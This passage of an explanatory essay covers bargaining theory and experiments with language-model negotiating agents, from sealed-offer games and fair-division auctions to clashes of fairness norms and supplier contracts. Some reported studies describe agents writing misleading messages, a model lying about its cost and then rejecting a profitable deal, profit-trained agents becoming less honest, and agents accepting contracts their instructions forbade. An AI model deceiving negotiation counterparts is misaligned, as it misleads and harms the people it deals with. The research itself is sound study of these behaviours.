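Tossing a coin to decide who makes the final offer evens out the shares, but it can waste much more than a quarter of the gains when the values follow other distributions. In *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Jo (2026) proved that the coin toss always realises at least 1/π, or about 32 percent, of the possible gains, and constructed a case in which it realises only about 46 percent. Later work raised the guarantee to about 37 percent.

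A designer who knows the distributions can do better. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure for any pair of independent distributions realises at least half of the possible gains, and no higher guarantee is possible. Private information by itself can therefore destroy a large share of the surplus even under ideal rules, but not most of it.

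### Language models in the sealed-offer game

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models play the sealed-offer game for up to six rounds. Each round, both agents sent a price and a free-text message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint as soon as the bid reached the ask. The items were cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each of five models played a copy of itself 80 times under each of four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range that limit came from.

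The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's was between 2.10 and 3.00, so a trade was always worthwhile and the 1983 theorem didn't apply. A marketplace could have fixed the price at 2.10 dollars. Without a fixed price, the models still closed between 97.5 and 100 percent of the deals.

They were less impressive as strategists. Standard models of bargaining predict that an agent that knows both limits will get most of the surplus, although these models use somewhat different rules. In the experiment, the uninformed agent got more. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus in percent, counting a failed deal as zero:

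| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4 | 69.4 | 35.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 59.2 | 33.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1 | 58.3 | 34.5 | 40.4 |

The opening offers help to explain this. Uninformed agents started near the favourable end of the range they had been given, and about two thirds of their first offers were beyond the other side's true limit. Informed agents made less aggressive first offers and conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything. Lacking information had much the same effect as committing to a tough position, while having it seems to have made agents content with any reasonable deal.

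However, the informed agents tended to write misleading messages. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, slightly above the midpoint of a similar scale. A second judge separated misleading statements from lies differently, but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

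Training for profit made the agents tougher and less honest, both as buyers and as sellers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gain. A trained buyer facing an uninformed seller lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus, and a trained seller facing an uninformed buyer raised it by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. When both sides used the same trained model, they closed fewer deals than when both used the untrained model.

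These results come from models playing against themselves, and ignorance gave no apparent advantage with the untrained Qwen3-8B. A marketplace therefore shouldn't count on informed agents to bargain less aggressively with uninformed ones, especially if their owners train them on profits.

### How much agents should know about each other

If private values cause the trouble, a marketplace could try to make them public. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in three settings. In the first, two agents bartered goods without money. In the second, a seller and a buyer negotiated a price in up to six messages. In the third, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on until a bid was below the ask.

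They compared exact values with coarser information. In barter and auctions, the coarse version ranked the other side's values without giving numbers. In bargaining, it revealed only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. The table shows results for models playing against copies of themselves. Barter and auction figures are percentages of the possible gains. The bargaining score is 1 for an equal split, about 0.15 for a split of 96 to 4, and 0 for no deal.

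| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Barter | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
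| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Exact values reduced the gains from auctions for nine of the ten models. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the bids no longer reached the asking prices. Sellers asked for prices further above their costs with every model, buyers bid further below their values with nine of the ten, and with only one round neither side could make a concession. All six pairings of different models tested also did worse in auctions with exact values.

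In barter, a greedy agent can reduce the total gain even when the agents do trade. Suppose A has two units of X and B has two units of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If they swap everything, A gains 20 and B gains 180. If A gives only one X for both units of Y, A gains 65 and B gains 85. B still benefits, so it may accept, but the total falls from 200 to 150. If the agents could use money, A could swap everything and ask B for a payment, which would keep the total at 200. If A knows B's exact values, it can work out how much it can demand before B is better off refusing.

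Exact values helped weaker traders such as Claude Sonnet 5 find better swaps. They also helped almost every model when there were ten goods to trade instead of two, because good swaps were then harder to find. GPT-5.1 improved from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the possible gains.

The bargaining results show how easily an agreement can be one-sided. With exact values, Grok 4.7 always reached a deal, up from 80 percent, but nearly all the surplus went to whichever side made the first offer. GPT-5.1 often waited to make the last possible offer, which the other side could only accept or reject. It did so in 17 of 30 negotiations with exact values and 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than in its previous proposal.

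Agents with less information also lost profitable deals by exaggerating. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.40 told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. It then turned down a final offer of 26, giving up a profit of 3.60, apparently to stay consistent with its lie.

One remedy is to give the agents' exact values only to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose a barter deal that both agents could accept or reject. When this mediator had exact values, the deals achieved nearly the maximum gains. But the experimenters supplied those values. In a real marketplace, the mediator would have to ask the agents, who would again have reasons to lie.

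### One rule, two estimates

Even honest agents that share a rule can fail to trade. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a seller's agent and a buyer's agent each estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. Producing the item costs nothing, so this value is the whole surplus. The seller's principal commits its agent to leaving the buyer a certain share of the value, and the buyer's principal commits its agent to demanding a certain share. Neither principal can change its share later.

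Suppose both choose an equal split. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 14 dollars, it asks for 7. If the buyer's agent estimates 12 dollars, it pays at most 6, and the deal fails. In general, if the seller promises a share η of its estimate m_S and the buyer demands a share σ of its estimate m_B, they trade only if

(1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B.

With equal shares, the seller's estimate must be no higher than the buyer's. A more generous promise leaves a margin for error. If the seller promised the buyer 60 percent, it would ask for 5.60 dollars and the buyer's agent would accept.

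The effect of verification depends on what it proves. If the seller proved that its agent followed the equal-split rule, that would reassure a buyer who suspected cheating, but the price would still be 7 dollars and the buyer's cap would still be 6.

The seller could instead reveal the evidence behind its estimate. One of Xie's examples shows why this may not be enough. The value is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and each agent sees a signal of whether it is high or low. The seller's signal is right 78 percent of the time and the buyer's 72 percent. Suppose the seller's signal is high and the buyer's is low:

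| What the agents know | Seller's estimate | Price | Buyer's estimate | Buyer's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own signals | 2.56 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Buyer also sees seller's signal | 2.56 | 1.28 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| Both see both signals | 2.16 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.08 |

The buyer and seller trade only when both see all the evidence. The buyer may then want to hide a high signal, because revealing it would raise the price. If the seller promises 40 percent while the buyer demands 50, evidence can't help, because they disagree about the split. Proof also can't establish what the item is truly worth.

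Verification can still change what the principals ask for. In another of Xie's examples, the buyer's principal demands 25 percent of the value when the seller can't prove that it prices with restraint, but only 5 percent when it can. The seller also earns more, provided the proof isn't too expensive. But sellers may offer less proof than is best for everyone when the benefits go mainly to buyers, and more when it mostly helps sellers justify high prices.

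### Auctions from equal endowments

Nothing in the procedures described so far stops a rich principal from outbidding a poor one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. The agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and priority in a queue. If two assistants want the same holiday apartment, one could let the other have it in return for currency, then spend that currency on something its user cares about more.

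The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an envy test for a fair distribution. Nobody should prefer another person's bundle of goods, including any money they haven't spent, to their own. Suppose A and B each have 100 credits to spend on a night on a computing cluster, a laboratory robot and a session with a human expert. They value these as follows:

| | Cluster | Robot | Expert |
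|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 48 | 12 | 40 |

If they can share the night on the cluster, prices of about 86 credits for the cluster, 43 for the robot and 71 for the expert balance supply and demand. A spends its credits on the robot and two thirds of the night, and B spends its credits on the expert and the remaining third. Each could have afforded the other's bundle, so neither envies the other. A values its bundle at 70, and B values its own at 56. No other division has a higher product of values, so the market outcome is Nash's solution when having no deal is worth zero to each agent. This is always true when the items are divisible and each agent's values add up.

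### Items that nobody can share

Suppose the cluster can serve only one of the agents. The maximum Nash welfare rule still picks the allocation with the highest product of the agents' values. It gives A the cluster and the robot, worth 90 to A, and gives B the expert, worth 40 to B, for a product of 3,600. But B now envies A, because A's bundle would be worth 60 to B.

If A gets only the cluster, which it values at 60, and B gets the robot and the expert, which it values at 52, neither envies the other. But the product of the two values falls to 3,120, and their total falls from 130 to 112. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this kind of loss as the "price of fairness".

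Envy-freeness can't be a general requirement for such items, since two agents that both want a single item can't both get it. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximum Nash welfare offers a weaker guarantee when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. Under this guarantee, any envy disappears if we ignore one item in the envied bundle. Without the cluster, A's bundle would be worth only 12 to B.

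Money can help agents divide items that they can't share. *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) describes a procedure in which two agents bid to be the seller, and the lower bidder wins. The seller then sets item prices that add up to its bid. The other agent buys whatever it likes at those prices, and the seller keeps the money and the unsold items. Neither agent has to tell anyone how much it values the items.

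Maximum Nash welfare depends on reported values, so B could gain by misreporting its own. If B claims that the cluster is worth 70 to it, the robot nothing and the expert 30, the rule gives B both the cluster and the expert and leaves A with only the robot. The true value to B of the cluster and the expert together is 88, more than twice what it gets by being honest.

For a single item, a sealed-bid auction can remove the incentive to lie. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, an agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value. Agents don't always bid this way, however. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value every time and the other did so only 3.3 percent of the time, although the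 agent that valued the item most won every auction.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal endowments, more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they win. Their auctions would also need some way to represent people who have no agent or don't want to use one.

### Who sets the rules

The most serious objection is that whoever writes the marketplace's rules still has to decide who gets how much. When values are uniformly distributed, letting the seller make the only offer gives it twice as much as the buyer. In Erdogan and colleagues' shortest negotiations, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information got 97.3 percent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they had to respond to one. In the auctions, telling only the buyers the exact values reduced the sellers' share for all four models tested, and telling only the sellers increased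 it.

An operator can also keep part of the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how to find the procedure that earns a broker the most. With uniform values, this broker allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Of the possible gains, 50 percent are lost, the broker keeps 25 percent, and the seller and the buyer get 12.5 percent each. With sealed offers and no broker, the seller and the buyer would each get 42 percent.

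Defenders of marketplaces can reply that someone has to choose a rule anyway. Two developers who build Nash's solution into their agents are also deciding the split in advance. A marketplace's rules at least apply to everyone who uses it, and outsiders can inspect them. Traders can go elsewhere if the operator takes too much, and they may reject a procedure that plainly favours the other side. If the same principals sometimes buy and sometimes sell, they have little reason to prefer rules that favour either role.

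This reply is convincing when traders have a real choice of marketplaces. But buyers and sellers each tend to go where the other side already is, so one marketplace may end up with most of the trade. Even competing operators may favour whichever side finds it easier to leave. If the rules favour sellers, principals who only ever buy would need some say in those rules, since a better bargaining agent can't win back what the rules have already given to the sellers.

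## Will separately built agents agree on what is fair?

Most rules for dividing a surplus work only if both agents follow the same rule. In the 12-dollar sale, agents using Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or the egalitarian rule would still agree, because all three set the price at 8 dollars. In the computing-time problem, the three rules divide the time differently. If A's developer chose Nash's rule and B's developer chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's agent asks for 66.7 percent of the computing time and B's agent asks for 38.2 percent. These claims add up to 104.9 percent, so if neither agent gives way, both get nothing.

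Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash between parties who follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They argue that the danger depends on whether the bargaining problem is symmetric.

### What impartial principles can rule out

Suppose Alice's agent and Bob's agent each buy a concert ticket, and the friends enjoy the evening only if they go to the same concert. Bach is worth 3 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to Alice and 3 to Bob, so the problem looks the same if they swap places. A welfare function scores each outcome by how good it is for the group, and it is impartial if swapping the parties' payoffs doesn't change the score. Every impartial welfare function allows the agents to choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which is worth 2.5 on average to each friend.

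Impartiality can also help in asymmetric problems. In the earlier example without payments, one agreement gives A and B payoffs of 15 and 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11. An impartial welfare function must score 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1. Both parties do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1, so if the function also scores outcomes higher when everyone is better off, it must score the first agreement higher. B therefore can't defend a demand for 11 on any principle that meets both conditions.

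This excludes B's most extreme demand but doesn't end the dispute if the parties can use lotteries. The Nash and utilitarian rules select the first agreement every time. The egalitarian rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of the other agreement, because that gives both parties 10.33 on average.

### What they leave in dispute

Now suppose Bach is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. If the agents buy tickets for different concerts, both friends still get 0.

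| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and Nash's rule selects the coin toss. Agents can therefore clash even if neither is selfish. If Alice's agent is egalitarian and Bob's is utilitarian, Alice's agent buys a ticket for Stravinsky, which Bob prefers, and Bob's agent buys one for Bach, which Alice prefers, so both friends spend the evening alone.

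Much of this dispute is about units. If we double Bob's payoffs, Bach gives the friends 4 and 2 and Stravinsky gives them 2 and 4, so the problem becomes symmetric. Someone who thinks units of utility are arbitrary should therefore accept the coin toss, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also recommends. Someone who thinks one unit means the same for Alice as for Bob has no reason to accept the doubling.

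### Agents trained together and agents trained apart

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether such clashes occur between agents that learn by trial and error. They used four environments. Two have one obvious way to cooperate:

- the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma
- the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2.

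The other two have competing ways to cooperate:

- a repeated version of the asymmetric concert problem
- an asymmetric Coin Game. The players can take one kind of coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take the other kind. Always taking the shared coins gives the largest total, but a more equal result requires letting the player who gains less take some coins alone.

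They also used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In a version of tit-for-tat, agents learn a joint plan that maximises a chosen welfare function and punish departures from it. The welfare function was either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

In the first two environments, agents usually cooperated even if they had trained separately. In the asymmetric environments, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. The LOLA agents had no explicit welfare function, but those from separate training runs on the concert problem learned to choose different concerts and failed to coordinate when paired. Developers can therefore end up with incompatible agents without choosing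 a principle of fairness.

The table shows scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First agent's principle | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
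| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents held opposed principles, they scored 0.12 with the principles assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the clash does harm only when the player who gains less from the shared coins wants equality. That player takes coins alone, and the other treats this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that followed a different impartial principle. When the principles are swapped, neither player takes coins that the other objects to.

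The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that had access to each other's rewards, and the researchers discarded some runs in which the agents hadn't learned to play properly. The results show that normative disagreement can ruin cooperation, but not how often it would do so between today's agents.

### Agents that can switch principles

The "either" agents in the table are norm-adaptive, meaning they can follow different principles in different circumstances. Such an agent starts with one welfare function from a list. If the other side seems to be following another principle on the list, the agent picks again. It punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list can explain.

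Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. Making the first agent flexible also lowered another score slightly, from 0.92 to 0.85. In the repeated concert problem, agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no principle in common.

A flexible agent can also be exploited. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents would both accept either the Bach or the Stravinsky concert, and each picks one at random every evening until they match. They match half the time, so they waste one evening on average before they agree. If Alice's agent starts picking Bach, which she prefers, 90 percent of the time, the chance of a match is still one half, but nine out of ten agreements are now on Bach. Alice gains without any added delay. Bob's agent can respond by picking Stravinsky 90 percent of the time, but then they match only 18 percent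 of the time and waste about four and a half evenings on average.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable. Suppose Alice's agent favours Bach and Bob's favours Stravinsky, and neither wants to give the other a reason to hold out for more. Bob's agent must then ensure that Alice averages no more than 2 by insisting on Bach, which is what she would get by accepting Stravinsky. Likewise, Alice's agent must ensure that Bob averages no more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky, which is what he would get by accepting Bach. They could reach these payoffs by meeting at each concert a third of the time and missing each other the remaining third. Any agreement that wastes less gives at least one of them more than this limit. Yudkowsky's proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness involves the same kind of loss.

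The outcome can be much worse if the agents punish each other. Alice's agent hurts Bob most by always choosing Bach, and Bob's agent hurts Alice most by always choosing Stravinsky. If both do this, they never choose the same concert again. Renegotiating after a clash can limit the damage, but only if there are some outcomes both agents would accept.

### Do language models share an idea of fairness?

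Developers train language models on much of the same text, so agents from different companies might have similar ideas of a fair split. Later training could make their ideas differ.

The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the Ultimatum Game, where people offer about 40 percent of the total on average, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

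In another game, both players demand a share at the same time and get nothing if the demands exceed the whole. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent. Two such agents would both get what they demanded but leave 18 to 36 percent unclaimed. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent, so most pairs of averages added up to no more than the whole.

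The models differed much more in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while smaller ones also played each other. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap, because after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1 percent.

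Cooperation rates also changed between model generations, rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models and falling from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across OpenAI's small models. An agent may therefore behave differently after its principal upgrades to a new version. However, more cooperative models didn't demand less in bargaining, so these figures are weak evidence of what the models treat as a fair split.

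Affonso attributes the similarities to shared training text and the differences to each developer's later training, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models' fairness in bargaining comes from their initial training, and that further training to maximise reward made negotiating agents' deals lopsided. Both findings fit Affonso's explanation.

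Other experiments found that models differ in what they will offer and accept. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all of the four models except DeepSeek accepted less than people do, and GPT accepted as little as 1 dollar in all 100 simulated Ultimatum Games. An agent that accepts so little won't cause a clash over fairness, but it is easy to exploit.

Different models can respond differently to the same instruction. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that, when told to be selfless, Claude Opus 4.8 kept nothing in one version of the test and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 36 percent in another. The versions differed in how the models reasoned, which may explain part of the gap.

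Even a single model may not have one stable principle of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models, now outdated, to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one example, three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another. Maximizing the total value gives them 80 and 40, while doing the best for the worse-off person gives them 45 and 65. Giving them exactly equal value, 35 each, leaves one good unused.

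In problems like this, people often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did and more often proposed divisions in which nobody envied anyone else. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick from a list of divisions instead of proposing one, however, they consistently favoured equality. Two copies of the same model could therefore disagree if their principals worded the task differently.

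### Mixed pairs that did better

If developers gave their models incompatible norms, we might expect mixed pairs to do worse than two copies of the same model. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found that they often did better. Two agents shared a pool of resources that each needed for its own private projects. They exchanged up to five messages each and then submitted their purchases. If they claimed more of any resource than there was, both got nothing for that round. The table shows results for the scenarios with the most conflict, where efficiency is the joint reward as a percentage of the best possible:

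| Pair | Rounds with excessive claims (%) | Efficiency (%) | Rounds with the best joint plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 22.7 | 68.2 | 38.4 |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 63.7 | 27.5 |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Sonnet and GPT | 10.6 | 79.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT and Qwen | 16.9 | 74.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen and Sonnet | 29.4 | 63.8 | 21.9 |

The mixed pairs' advantage came mainly from making excessive claims less often, perhaps because two copies of a model are more likely to insist on the same resource. The mixed pairs didn't find the best plan more often than GPT-5 Mini did with its own copy.

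This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the hardest case. Yao and colleagues generated scenarios in which each agent could earn the same amount alone and the best joint plan could favour either one. These problems are close to symmetric, so the main impartial principles recommend similar divisions.

### Whether an equal split is obvious enough

Agents may not need the same theory of fairness to reach agreement if one outcome stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such outcomes focal points. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. In bargaining, an equal split is the natural candidate for a focal point.

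Language models can use focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinated at least as well as people. In one game with conflicting interests, two players each assigned every disc on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agreed on a disc, the player they chose got its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. An obvious convention is to give each disc to the nearest player.

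The researchers matched OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B with recorded human choices. The people averaged 32.0 points and the model 28.5. The smaller GPT-oss-20B averaged almost the same as the larger model, but the people matched with it averaged only 18.8. Telling the larger model to be greedy slightly lowered its average, to 27.3.

Principals may also push their agents toward equal splits. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 participants, in which people disapproved of low offers from a language model acting for someone. A company might therefore have its agent offer half to avoid complaints.

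But Aharon and colleagues point out that players who find different outcomes salient may have no common focal point. They found that models from the same family coordinated better. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on a list, even though the order was random. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to people worked much better, which suggests that developers could create focal points by agreeing on a few instructions.

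Unequal stakes also make it unclear whether agents should split the goods or the gains equally. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a test in which two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. A unit of A is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and a unit of B is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Splitting each good equally gives both agents 150. If each takes all of the good it values more, both get 200. The agents can therefore split the gains equally without waste, but not by splitting each good equally.

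Yao and colleagues saw this kind of waste in their experiment, where agents sometimes settled for an equal split instead of working out a plan with a larger joint reward. An equal split will probably work for a simple sale where both sides know the surplus, but it is much less likely to settle a dispute over goods that the parties value differently, or between parties who contributed different amounts.

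### A test with more than one fair answer

The missing experiment would pair current models from different developers in problems where respectable principles disagree. Albayaydh and Zhao's problem would serve with one change. Suppose each unit of A is worth 4 to the first agent instead of 2, and both agents know all the values:

| Principle | Units of A that go to the second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
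|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or Nash | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 11.8 | 353 | 212 |
| Egalitarian | 40 | 240 | 240 |

In every row, the second agent gets all of B. Researchers could first ask each model which division is fair, without telling it which side it would represent, and then have it negotiate for each side against copies of itself and against other developers' models. The original symmetric problem would serve as a control. If mixed pairs failed to agree more often than identical pairs only in the asymmetric version, and mostly when their earlier answers had differed, normative disagreement would be the likely cause. If mixed pairs failed no more often than identical pairs, developers could worry less about such disagreement, at least until the next generation of models. Running the same test on models before and after each developer's later training would show whether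 that training makes their ideas of fairness differ more.

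## Do language-model agents reach efficient and even deals?

If agents already reached efficient and even deals without a division rule, developers would have less reason to agree on one. The experimental results seem to conflict: language models realised about 95 percent of the possible surplus in one study and about 60 percent in another. The results differ partly because of what the researchers measured. When agents haggle only over a price, as in the 12-dollar sale, any deal they reach is efficient. When the contract also covers quantities or delivery dates, they can agree on terms that waste much of the surplus. Agents can also take too long to agree, or leave one side with almost all of the gain.

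### Buying stock from a supplier

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a shop. The supplier makes each unit for $30 and the shop resells it for $60, but the shop gets nothing for units it can't sell. Only the shop's agent knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

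The order quantity determines the total surplus, and the payment determines how the agents split it. The best order equals average demand, because a missed sale and an unsold unit each cost 30 dollars. A supplier that doesn't know whether demand averages 40 or 80 units might suggest 60 as a compromise. That order would waste about 38 percent of the possible surplus if the average is 40, and about 17 percent if it is 80. When the supplier's agent moved first, it proposed about 60 units on average.

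The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. If the shop moves first, its offer reveals its demand and the two settle immediately. If the supplier moves first, it makes an offer that only a shop with high demand would accept, and a shop with low demand makes a counteroffer. Negotiations in this equilibrium take 1.25 rounds on average.

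Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and realised 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Poor contract terms caused most of the lost surplus, and failed deals caused only about a quarter.

The delay matters because the parties discount later deals, as in Rubinstein's game. Their discount factors ranged from 0.9 to 0.4, so each extra round cost a party between 10 and 60 percent of its profit. Across the four combinations of factors that Liang and Xu tried, delay cost another 21 to 34 percent of the possible surplus. Three models that were almost equally efficient before this deduction ended up far apart:

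| Model | Average rounds | Surplus before delay (%) | Surplus after delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7 | 50.8 |

Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test, because a round between two language models takes only seconds. A company would lose almost nothing from two more rounds if its agents finished on their own, but it could lose a lot if a manager had to approve every offer.

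A high rate of agreement can also hide bad deals. Agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, but 36.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one. Each provider's best model never made this mistake when it played itself, and the middle-tier models made it in 0.6 percent of negotiations.

### What determines the split

Both agents knew both discount factors, so they could tell which side had more to lose from delay. When the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 70.9 percent of the surplus on average, compared with about 91 percent in equilibrium. When the factors were swapped, buyers got 40.2 percent, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. Being more patient therefore increased an agent's share, but by much less than the theory predicts.

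Liang and Xu estimated how much of the variation in the buyer's share came from four factors: patience, the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who moved first. Together, the four factors explained only 15.4 percent of the variation. Liang and Xu used the Shapley value to divide this explained portion among the factors and attributed 90 percent of it to patience, which is about 14 percent of the total variation. They didn't include the model's provider as a factor, and patience would probably have looked less important if the range of discount factors had been narrower.

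A principal can also set its agent's patience, because the agent acts on the discount factor in its prompt. That factor needn't match how much its principal actually loses from delay. When the seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average with a prompt that gave it as 0.9. But when the buyer's true factor was 0.9, five models did better with a prompt that understated it. These tests changed one side's prompt at a time, and the other agent took the stated factor as fact, whereas real counterparts would have reason to doubt it.

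The provider made a large difference too. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The table shows the buyer's share, in percent, for each pairing of the three providers' best models:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
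| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max gets a 91.4 percent share when it plays itself but only about 60 percent from the other two sellers, so the higher figure comes largely from its weakness as a seller. All three models are in their providers' top tier, so the tier alone wouldn't have predicted who got more. Liang and Xu couldn't determine what produces these differences. The providers ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, although GPT-5-mini's average share as a buyer rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

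The buyer's share averaged 53.5 percent across all nine models, but the averages for individual models ranged from 37.9 to 91.4 percent. Evenness has to be measured deal by deal, because a model with an average of exactly 50 percent could be alternating between splits of 90 to 10 and 10 to 90.

### Contracts with several terms

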